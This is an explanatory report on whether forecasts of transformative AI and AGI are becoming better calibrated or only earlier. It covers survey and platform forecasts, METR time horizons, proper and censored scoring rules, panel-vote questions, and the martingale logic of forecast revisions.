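# Are AI timeline forecasts getting better calibrated or merely shorter? Tests of forecast accuracy for transformative AI

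## What a timeline forecast says and how accuracy is measured

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Since about 2018, published timelines for AI that can match people at most work have moved from mid-century or later to the 2030s or sooner. It is hard to tell whether forecasters have become better at prediction or just name earlier dates. The usual way to judge forecasters is to compare many forecasts with many outcomes, but this event happens only once and has not happened yet.

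### Reading a distribution over dates

A complete timeline forecast gives a probability for every date. Forecasters usually draw it as a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the event will have happened by each year, such as 30% by 2040. "Human-level AI by 2035" is incomplete because it omits how likely the forecaster considers other dates, such as 2030 or 2060. The median date is where the curve crosses 50%. The quartiles are where it crosses 25% and 75%, so the forecaster assigns a 50% probability to the event happening between them. The curve may never reach 100%, because the event might never happen.

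The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a standing panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. In April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065. Because those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, their probabilities have to be multiplied by 0.8, which gives an overall chance of AGI of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The even-odds date is then somewhere in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Still, it is about seven years later than 2050, a gap as large as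 many of the forecast changes that make news.

Surveys rarely collect a full probability distribution. In surveys by the research group AI Impacts, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a continuous distribution to each respondent's answers and combine the distributions (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Both steps require judgement, so two survey medians are comparable only if analysts used the same procedure for both.

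A median also doesn't show how much probability a forecast gives to early dates. In the 2023 survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), the combined forecast for machines that outperform people at every task had a median of 2047 but gave a 10% chance by 2027.

### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces the term to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky. Some modellers make it measurable by requiring a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

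AGI loosely means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a stricter definition. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asks its panellists when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists, which could be later than when it first exists.

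The AI Impacts surveys define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for machines that could carry out most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar.

Forecasts of these targets come from surveys, crowd platforms, recruited panels and explicit models. The best known are surveys of researchers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents and repeated the 2016 and 2022 questions almost word for word. Crowd platforms such as Metaculus let anyone forecast, score the participants, and combine their answers into a community forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute recruits a panel and questions the same people repeatedly. Some individuals and small teams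 build explicit models. One such team, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives that team's forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

| Source, and when it asked | Target | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | HLMI: every task | 2047 |
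| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Full automation of labour: every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI, as a majority of the panel judges it | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | First "weakly general" AI system | September 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |

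A forecasting platform has to write criteria that somebody can check. That narrows the target, and Sarma and colleagues think it probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates, so these dates don't show that Metaculus users are more optimistic than AI researchers. They also distinguish three moments that forecasters often treat as one: when a capability first exists, when companies deploy it widely, and when society measurably changes. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

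The 69-year gap between the two answers in the 2023 survey is harder to justify. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be close to doing every occupation, so the wording of the questions seems to explain much of the gap. Showing that timelines have moved therefore requires comparing answers to the same question.

### The time horizon

Many recent forecasts rest on a measurement by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people attempt most of them, and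 METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating task length to the chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours; the AI usually finishes them much faster. The 50% success rate is an average, and the AI's chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

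METR's time horizon estimates have wide error bars. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), also from METR, reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

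Forecasters often count doublings of the time horizon, but doublings are comparable only if each is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons without assuming this and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

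To turn a horizon into a timeline, forecasters must also guess how long a horizon the target requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list this guess among the "huge weaknesses" of their original method. They doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds to an AI that can replace human programmers.

### Calibration, discrimination and bias

Accuracy is closeness to what happens. A forecaster can fall short of it in quite different ways.

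Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose five of ten events happen. A forecaster who gives every event 50% is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Another gives 90% to the five that happen and 60% to the other five. This forecaster discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because none of the events given 60% happen.

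Bias is an average error in one direction, such as forecasting dates five years too late on average. With dates, bias and calibration are closely linked. If a forecaster is calibrated, about half of all milestones arrive before their median dates and about half arrive between the quartiles. When nearly everything arrives before its median, the forecasts are biased late. A single miss is weak evidence of bias or poor calibration, because even calibrated forecasters see about half their median dates pass before the milestone arrives. For example, Metaculus users once put the median for "weakly general" AI at January 2026 (The Decoder, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*), and that month passed with the question still open.

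Forecasters combine calibration and discrimination in one number with a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they state the probabilities they believe. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. If they believe 70%, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% would worsen it to 0.25.

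The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, with the sign reversed so that lower is again better. Todd (2026) admits in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* to having given a 7% chance that AI would solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize stature by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem. If that counts as the event, the forecast's logarithmic score is −ln 0.07, or 2.66. A forecast of 70% would have scored 0.36.

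The two rules differ most on extreme mistakes. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the Brier score is 0.98, and it only rises to 0.998 if the forecast was 0.1%. The logarithmic score rises from 4.6 to 6.9 for the same change, and it is infinite if the forecast was 0%. This matters for timelines because much of the argument is about small probabilities of early arrival.

### Moving every date by the same amount

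Most of what follows depends on an invented example in which someone forecast the dates of four AI milestones and all four came sooner than predicted.

| Milestone | Forecast | Actual | Error | Error if every forecast moves five years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 2021 | 3 years late | 2 years early |
| B | 2026 | 2024 | 2 years late | 3 years early |
| C | 2030 | 2022 | 8 years late | 3 years late |
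| D | 2032 | 2025 | 7 years late | 2 years late |

Mean squared error measures the accuracy of forecast dates, much as the Brier score measures the accuracy of probabilities. For the original forecasts it is (9 + 4 + 64 + 49) / 4 = 31.5. After the move it is (4 + 9 + 9 + 4) / 4 = 6.5. The error fell by about four fifths, even though the forecaster learned nothing about the milestones. Both the original and the moved forecasts wrongly put B before C.

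Mean squared error always equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors, which here is 5² + 6.5 = 31.5. Shifting every forecast date by the same amount can remove the bias but does not change the variance.

A new forecaster with a mean squared error of 10 on the same four milestones would improve on the old forecasts' 31.5, but subtracting five years from the old forecasts would reduce the error even further. New forecasts show added skill only if they beat the old ones moved earlier by a constant. The same comparison works for probabilities. An old curve is moved five years earlier by using its value for 2035 as the forecast for 2030, and the shifted and new forecasts are then both scored.

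The five-year correction was calculated from the outcomes, and a benchmark built with hindsight is unfairly hard to beat. The correction should use only what people knew when the new forecasts were made. At the end of 2022 only A and C had arrived, with an average error of 5.5 years. Moving the forecasts for B and D 5.5 years earlier gives a mean squared error of 7.25, against 26.5 for the uncorrected forecasts, so the crude correction would still have worked well. It would have overshot slightly, because the milestones that arrive first tend to be the ones whose forecasts were too late by the widest margin, and a correction estimated from them will tend to be too large.

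Todd compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. The comparison is informal, and Todd is one of the forecasters being compared. But if it is roughly right, almost anyone who shortened their timelines in 2025 would have scored better, whether or not they had a reason for the change.

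### Why forecasts might have shortened

Forecasts may be changing in response to surprising evidence, as they should. Lifland and colleagues changed theirs in November 2026 chiefly because METR reported that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. They took this to imply that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

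A forecaster can also correct an old bias. Todd's early forecasts often split the difference between a slow historical trend and a faster recent one, and actual progress followed the faster one. Todd noticed this, adjusted by the end of 2025, and did better afterwards. The improvement is real, but it may be no larger than the constant would have produced.

The causes may also be social. Forecasters read one another, and a date can become respectable without anyone learning anything new about AI. An open platform's median can also fall without any individual changing their mind, if enthusiasts join and sceptics leave. Most sources can't guard against this, but the Forecasting Research Institute can, by comparing the same participants' answers over time.

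Even a single revision to a forecast is likely to mix new evidence with changes in method or mood. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Some of the reason was evidence, because newly tested models had kept to the fast trend. The team had also switched to METR's revised task suite, on which horizons since 2023 double every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks this difference is likely to reflect a slightly different mix of tasks. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon that such an AI would need from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 impressive. The revised date doesn't show whether that cut was sound judgement or mood.

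## Scoring a forecast of an event that happens once

One outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was good, because the forecast allows for the event either happening or not. Calibration can only be measured across many forecasts, since a single event's frequency is always 0% or 100%. Sarma and colleagues put resolved forecasts first in their list of what AI forecasting lacks.

### A thousand forecasters and one outcome

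Asking more people does not make a one-time event easier to score, because they are all forecasting the same outcome. Suppose all 2,778 respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey had given a 70% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some date. Either all of them would see the event happen or none would, so the observed frequency would be 100% or 0%, and even a perfectly calibrated crowd would look badly calibrated.

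Averaging many forecasts tends to cancel the quirks of individual respondents, so a large survey is a good measure of what the field thinks. Averaging does not cancel errors that respondents share, and AI forecasters have a lot in common, since they read the same papers and use the same products. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, their combined forecast is only as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. A thousand forecasters are therefore equivalent to about two independent ones if the correlation is 0.5, and about ten if it is 0.1. Nobody knows the correlation for AGI forecasts, because estimating it would require outcomes to compare the forecasts with.

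The same problem affects agreement between methods. Modellers, survey respondents and platform users can all see one another's dates, so the methods' errors probably aren't separate. Sarma and colleagues think the move to earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it, but that reasoning depends on separate errors.

Asking each person for more dates doesn't help either. If someone gives probabilities for 2030, 2040 and 2050, a single arrival date settles all three forecasts.

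### How many questions it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to each of a series of independent events whose true probability is 80%. The first event reveals very little. If it happens, the evidence favours 90% over 80% by 9 to 8, and if it doesn't, 80% is favoured by 2 to 1. Ten events don't reveal much more, because even if 90% were right, eight or fewer would happen about a quarter of the time.

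A common statistical standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real error. By that standard, it takes about 85 questions to detect that a forecaster gives 90% forecasts for events that happen 80% of the time, and about 107 to detect the opposite mistake. If two people answer separate sets of questions, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 90%, each needs about 200 questions before the difference is clear. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article about a quick test of forecasting ability, also says that telling forecasters apart reliably takes around 100 questions.

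Bosse's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* reaches a similar conclusion by simulating tournaments between a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, and forecasters whose probabilities contain random noise. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. With 100 questions, a standard significance test detected even a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time.

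Unlike those simulated questions, questions about AI are not independent. If AI progress speeds up in general, milestones in coding, mathematics and robotics will tend to come early together, so a forecaster can get dozens of questions right or wrong for one underlying reason. By the formula above, 30 milestones whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much evidence as three independent ones.

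### Scoring a whole curve of dates

The Brier and logarithmic scores described earlier are for yes-or-no questions. Both have versions for a curve that covers every date.

The logarithmic version uses the density f, which is the slope of the cumulative curve, or the probability per year around a given date. If the event arrives at time t, the score is −ln f(t). Someone who spread 50% evenly over the 2030s gave 5% to each year, and would score −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, if AGI arrived in 2034.

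This score depends only on the density at the actual date, so near misses earn no credit. If AGI arrives in 2031, a forecaster who put 90% on 2030 and 1% on 2031 gets the same score as one who put 90% on 2060 and 1% on 2031.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does give credit for being close. Let F(s) be the probability that the event will have happened by time s. Then, for an event that arrives at time t,

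CRPS = ∫₀ᵗ F(s)² ds + ∫ₜ^∞ (1 − F(s))² ds.

This is the Brier score for the question "will it have happened by time s?", added up over every s. The first integral grows when a forecaster put too much probability on dates before the arrival, and the second grows when they put too much on dates after it. The result is in years. If someone names a single date with certainty, their CRPS is the number of years they missed by.

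AI forecasters often leave some probability for "never". If a curve levels off at 80%, for example, 1 − F never falls below 0.2, so the second integral grows without limit. To use the CRPS on such a forecast, an analyst has to pick an end date, such as 2100, and ignore everything after it.

### Scoring while the event has not happened

Both formulas need an arrival date, and AGI does not have one yet. Medical statisticians often face the same problem. When a study ends with some patients still alive, researchers know only that those patients will die after the study's last day. Statisticians call such observations right-censored, and survival analysis is the field that deals with them.

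The logarithmic score is easy to adapt to an event that has not happened yet. Analysts replace the density with the probability the forecaster gave to the event not happening by the check date c. The score is then −ln(1 − F(c)), where F(c) is the forecast probability that the event happens by c. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* that this score is proper, so it still rewards honest forecasts. Yanagisawa's *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) and *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) also give proofs for logarithmic scores of censored data.

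To see how much such a score can reveal, suppose two forecasters, A and B, each assign AGI a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of arriving in the next year whenever it has not arrived yet. A's hazard is about 16% a year and B's is about 3.6%, which puts their medians 4 and 19 years away. For forecasts made in 2026, the medians would be 2030 and 2045, a gap similar to those between published forecasts.

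If a forecaster's median is m years away, the probability of no AGI after t years is 2^(−t/m), and the probability density of AGI arriving at year t is (ln 2 / m) × 2^(−t/m).

| What happens | A gave this | B gave this | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI after 4 years | 0.500 | 0.864 | B, by 1.7 to 1 |
| No AGI after 10 years | 0.177 | 0.694 | B, by 3.9 to 1 |
| AGI exactly at year 4 | 0.0866 per year | 0.0315 per year | A, by 2.75 to 1 |

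The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of these odds. After four years without AGI, A's score is 0.69 and B's is 0.15. The gap of 0.55 corresponds to odds of 1.7 to 1.

These odds are low. Someone who started out trusting A and B equally would give B only a 63% chance of being the better forecaster if A's median date passed without AGI. Ten years without AGI would raise that to 80%, and the odds would reach 10 to 1 in B's favour only after almost 17 years. If AGI arrived on A's median date, B would still have a 27% chance. No arrival date could favour A by more than 4.75 to 1, the ratio of their hazards, and an arrival later than about year 11 would favour B.

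The evidence is weak because A put half its probability beyond year 4. If A had given a 95% chance of AGI within four years, four years without it would favour B by 17 to 1. A few years without AGI can therefore be strong evidence against a confident short timeline, but only weak evidence against a forecast with an early median and wide uncertainty.

### A censored score that favours early dates

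Adapting the CRPS to censored data is harder. In a well-known attempt, *Countdown Regression* (2018), Avati and colleagues proposed a "survival-CRPS" for medical predictions. If the event has happened, the score is the ordinary CRPS. If it has not, the score is only the first integral, from zero to the check date. Avati and colleagues said the score was proper, but Rindt and colleagues proved it was not.

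The flaw is easiest to see when everyone knows the check date in advance. Suppose analysts will score A's forecast at year 4. Any probability that A placed after year 4 worsens the score if AGI has arrived by then and has no effect if it has not, so A gains nothing by placing any there. A believes that the chance of AGI by year 4 is 50%, and reporting that honestly gives an expected score of 1.08, where lower is better. If A instead reports the same curve until just before year 4 and then has it jump to 100%, the expected score falls by a third, to 0.72, even though A does not believe that forecast. Rindt and colleagues built a numerical example in which a false distribution scored 1.6, better than the true distribution's 3.9.

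Comparing AI timeline forecasters by their survival-CRPS scores would give them a reason to predict that AGI will arrive sooner than they believe it will.

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) describe a general repair in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*. They cut off the forecast at the same date as the data and score what remains. For the CRPS, this means ending the second integral at the check date as well. A's honest and exaggerated curves are identical up to year 4, so they now get the same score. When the check date is random, the method averages over the check dates that fit the data. Jonkers and colleagues also tested scores whose weights depend on the forecast being evaluated, and in simulations some of these ranked a false forecast above the true one.

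Even a proper censored score tests only the part of the curve before the check. Two people who agree about the years up to 2026 get equal scores in 2026, although one may have a median of 2035 and the other of 2090. The combined forecast from the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If it has not arrived by then, the forecast will have a logarithmic score of −ln 0.9, or 0.11. The survey's median was 2047, but a median of 2147 with the same 10% chance would give the same score. Most arguments are about the median, which scores may not test for decades.

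### Milestones that have happened and milestones that have not

The proofs also assume that the check date does not depend on when the event happens. Retrospectives on AI forecasts can easily break this assumption, because a writer may wait for a striking breakthrough before looking up who predicted it. The writer then checks the forecasts when the progress they predicted looks slowest.

A bigger mistake is to look only at milestones that AI has reached. People may leave out the others because they have no dates to compare with the forecasts, but this makes even perfectly calibrated forecasts look too late.

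Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster predicts when 100 independent milestones will occur, each with a constant hazard and a median arrival time of 10 years. The table gives the expected results at four check dates.

| Years since the forecast | Milestones reached | Reached before the median date | Share of reached milestones that look early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 | 29 | 100% |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
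| 20 | 75 | 50 | 67% |
| 40 | 94 | 50 | 53% |

After five years, 29 of the 100 milestones have been reached, which is the number the forecaster predicted. All 29 came early, by 7.6 years on average, so a reviewer who looked only at those would wrongly conclude that the forecaster was badly biased towards late dates. This false impression fades slowly and is still noticeable after 20 years.

An analyst can avoid the error by scoring all 100 milestones, using the censored logarithmic score for those that AI has not reached. A simpler check is to compare the number reached by a given date with the number the forecaster expected by then. The analyst can also select milestones by their forecasts instead of their outcomes. About half of all the milestones whose median dates have passed should have happened by those dates.

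This error makes it hard to interpret the claim that AI keeps arriving ahead of schedule. A list of milestones that came sooner than expected can result from forecast dates that were too late or from checking perfect forecasts early. Telling these two causes apart requires looking at the milestones missing from the list.

### Deciding whether the event has happened

It can be difficult to settle whether AGI has arrived, as two long-running questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus show. One is about when a developer will announce the first "weakly general" AI system, and the other drops the word "weakly". Each requires a single unified system to meet four criteria.

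| | "Weakly general" AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge or reasoning | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
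| Acting in a world | Explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a model car from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware |

Neither question has a recorded resolution. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was still listed as open in November 2026. The weaker question was open in mid-2026, when the forecasters' interquartile range ran from September 2026 to November 2029.

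Most of the criteria for weakly general AI now look easy. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported in February that Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, considered three of the four met. By his count, GPT-3 had passed the Winograd test, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. But those are three different models, and the question requires a single system to meet all four criteria. Somebody also has to run the tests, and an AI company has little commercial reason to test its latest model on a 1984 game under the question's limits.

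The Turing test criterion refers to a prize that no longer exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a post that tries to work out what the criterion requires, explains that the organisers last used the traditional format in 2018. They held one more contest in 2019, without judges, and then stopped. The post argues that the Turing test criterion was the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the AI fail. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), was resolved as "Ambiguous", so forecasts on it can't be meaningfully scored.

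A forecaster's score on the weakly general question will therefore depend on how fast AI improved, whether anyone tested the right system on an old game, and how moderators interpreted a defunct competition. Someone who judged the technology perfectly could still be wrong by years. Forecasters also differ in how closely they read the criteria. Some may be answering the question in the title and forecasting AGI as they imagine it, so scoring them by the detailed criteria would judge them on something they never tried to predict.

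### Scoring forecasters against one another

If the true outcome is decades away or hard to define, researchers can use reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups, ask each forecaster to predict the other group's median forecast, and score that prediction by how close it comes. If forecasters expect the other group to be careful and well informed, their best guess about its median should be their own best estimate of the truth. This gives them a reason to think hard, and they get a score within days.

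Forecasters who think the other group is wrong have an incentive to report the median they expect from that group instead of their own estimate. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2040 but expects the other group's median to be 50%. If that expectation is right, answering 20% gives a squared error of 0.09 and answering 50% gives zero. The two groups could also settle on a familiar published number without thinking about AI.

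Reciprocal scoring measures how well someone predicts informed opinion. A forecast that scores well is close to the truth if informed opinion is, but the score cannot detect an error that everyone shares. If the field expects AGI ten years too late, a forecaster who realises this and reports an earlier date gets a bad score. If everyone moved their dates ten years earlier in the same month, the scores would hardly change, whether or not the new dates were more accurate.

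A more modest use of such measures is to identify skilled forecasters when a tournament's questions will not resolve for years. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review ways to do this and include "intersubjective" measures, which compare forecasters with one another, as one of five categories. For this purpose, agreement with other forecasters only has to predict who is skilled, and researchers can test whether it does on questions that resolve soon.

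### Letting a panel decide

A panel vote is another substitute. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose AGI dates appeared in the previous section, panellists forecast how the panel itself will vote at a later date. Unlike reciprocal scoring, this method uses a judgement that people make once they can see how AI has developed.

The panel's first survey, in the summer of 2025, described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it outperforms any software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Respondents estimated what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the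 slow one.

The institute's report presented the 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress. In November 2025, critics pointed out that the figure was a predicted share of votes. A panellist who was 99% sure that 30% of the panel would vote "slow" should answer 30%, and so should one who was only 51% sure. Readers cannot infer the probability behind the answer, just as they cannot infer a candidate's chance of winning from a prediction that the candidate will get 55% of the vote.

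The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 25% to do so if it doesn't. The expected share of "rapid" votes is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 25% = 38%. The institute scores this question by squared error, so 38% is the panellist's best answer. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 25%.

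Critics also noted that "rapid" could be the closest of three scenarios to what happened without having come true. The institute quickly agreed to make that clear, and by early December it had also reworded the main finding. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute maintained that its broader conclusions did not depend on this question, one of 18.

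The new wording correctly describes what the institute asked, but panellists may have answered a different question. The question was more than three pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted reading it as a request for a probability. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so the 23% is an unknown mixture of predicted votes and probabilities.

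The institute had a good reason to ask about votes. People may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote would at least give the institute a definite result to score. The dispute showed how widely people can disagree. One of the report's authors said some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025, while one of the critics put the chance of AI reaching it by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand.

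In its 2026 question about AGI, the institute avoided confusing shares with probabilities by asking for the probability that a majority of the panel would say AGI exists. The forecast still depends partly on how the panel would judge. A panellist who thinks AGI has an 80% chance of existing by 2040, and that a majority would be only 50% likely to acknowledge it by then if it did exist, should put the chance of a majority by 2040 at about 40%. Scoring the forecast also requires the surveys to continue, and the institute has so far planned them only through 2028.

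## What the direction of revisions can reveal

Forecasters revise their AGI probabilities many times before anyone knows the outcome. Under probability theory, rational forecasters can't expect their revisions to go in a particular direction on average, because if they did, they should have moved already. Revisions can therefore be used to test forecasts before the event, but they mainly test consistency, and a consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong.

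### Why a rational probability has no predictable drift

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to a claim with a fixed deadline, such as "AGI by 2040", and a major test of AI systems is due next year. The forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance of impressive results, which would raise their probability to 50%. Any other results would lower it to 10%. Their expected probability after the test is therefore 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%, the same as today's.

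The two numbers have to match. Let pₜ be the forecaster's probability at time t, given everything they know then. By the law of total probability,

pₜ = Σ P(news) × P(claim given that news),

where the sum covers every piece of news that could arrive next. P(claim given that news) is exactly the probability that a rational forecaster will hold once the news is in. The right-hand side is therefore the average of all the probabilities the forecaster might hold next, so

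E[pₜ₊₁ | what the forecaster knows at t] = pₜ.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If the same forecaster had said 15% today, their beliefs would contradict each other, because they would expect, before learning anything new, to say 20% on average next year.

A rational forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of the next revision, though people often think otherwise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why in a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it, should be 99% sure that their probability is about to rise. The likely rise is one point and the unlikely fall is 99 points, so the expected change is zero.

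The deadline has to stay fixed, because "AGI within ten years" is a different claim every year and its probability may drift for good reasons. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) points out that if a forecaster publishes a probability distribution over dates, the rule applies to every deadline in it. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) proved a stronger result about whole distributions in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*. A sequence of forecasts for one event is calibrated, in their sense, exactly when the sequence is a martingale with the outcome added as its last term.

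AGI forecasts can't yet be checked against an outcome. Someone who said 30% every year, whatever happened in AI, would have a flawless record of revisions but might be useless as a forecaster.

### Why the median date behaves differently

Most news about timelines concerns median dates, which don't follow the martingale rule. Consider forecaster A from the previous section, who gives AGI a constant hazard of about 16% a year. A's median is always four years away, so it is 2030 in 2026 and becomes 2031 if 2027 arrives without AGI. The median moves one year later with each uneventful year, although A has learned nothing that changes the hazard estimate.

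Over the same year, A should expect no change, on average, in the probability for a fixed deadline. A's probability of AGI by 2030 starts at 50%. There is a 16% chance that AGI arrives during the year, which raises the probability to 100%, and an 84% chance that it doesn't, which lowers the probability to 41%. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes average to 50%. But A should expect the median date to end the year about three months later than it began, even after counting the cases in which AGI arrives and its actual date replaces the median.

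The size of the drift depends on the shape of the forecast. Some published timelines are built from yearly chances much like A's. As the research group Epoch AI explains it, a method by the researcher Tom Davidson multiplies together the chances of no AGI in each successive year and subtracts the result from 1. But if someone spreads their probability evenly over the 20 years from 2026 to 2046, their median is 2036, and a year without AGI moves it only six months later. If a forecaster gives even odds to A's hazard and B's much lower one, the median moves by 18 months, because an uneventful year also makes the lower hazard more plausible.

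The median does not move earlier in any of these cases. Waiting can only rule out early dates, so a median that moves earlier must reflect something else, such as new evidence, a new method or a change of mood. Under a constant, known hazard, waiting moves the median one year later each year, so a forecaster whose median stays at 2040 for five years has also shortened their timeline. If the median under such a hazard was 2050 in 2021, the passing of time alone would have moved it to 2055 by 2026. A forecaster who instead gives 2040 in 2026 has therefore moved it 15 years earlier for other reasons, rather than ten.

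So medians that keep getting earlier don't break any rule by themselves. Testing the revisions requires the probabilities that the same forecaster gave to the same deadline at each revision.

### How far a probability should travel

If a rational forecaster initially gives an event probability p, the chance that their forecast ever rises to a higher level q is at most p/q. Among the cases where the forecast reaches q, the event must happen at least a fraction q of the time, or the forecast would be too high. The event's overall probability, p, must therefore be at least q times the chance of reaching q, and dividing by q gives the bound.

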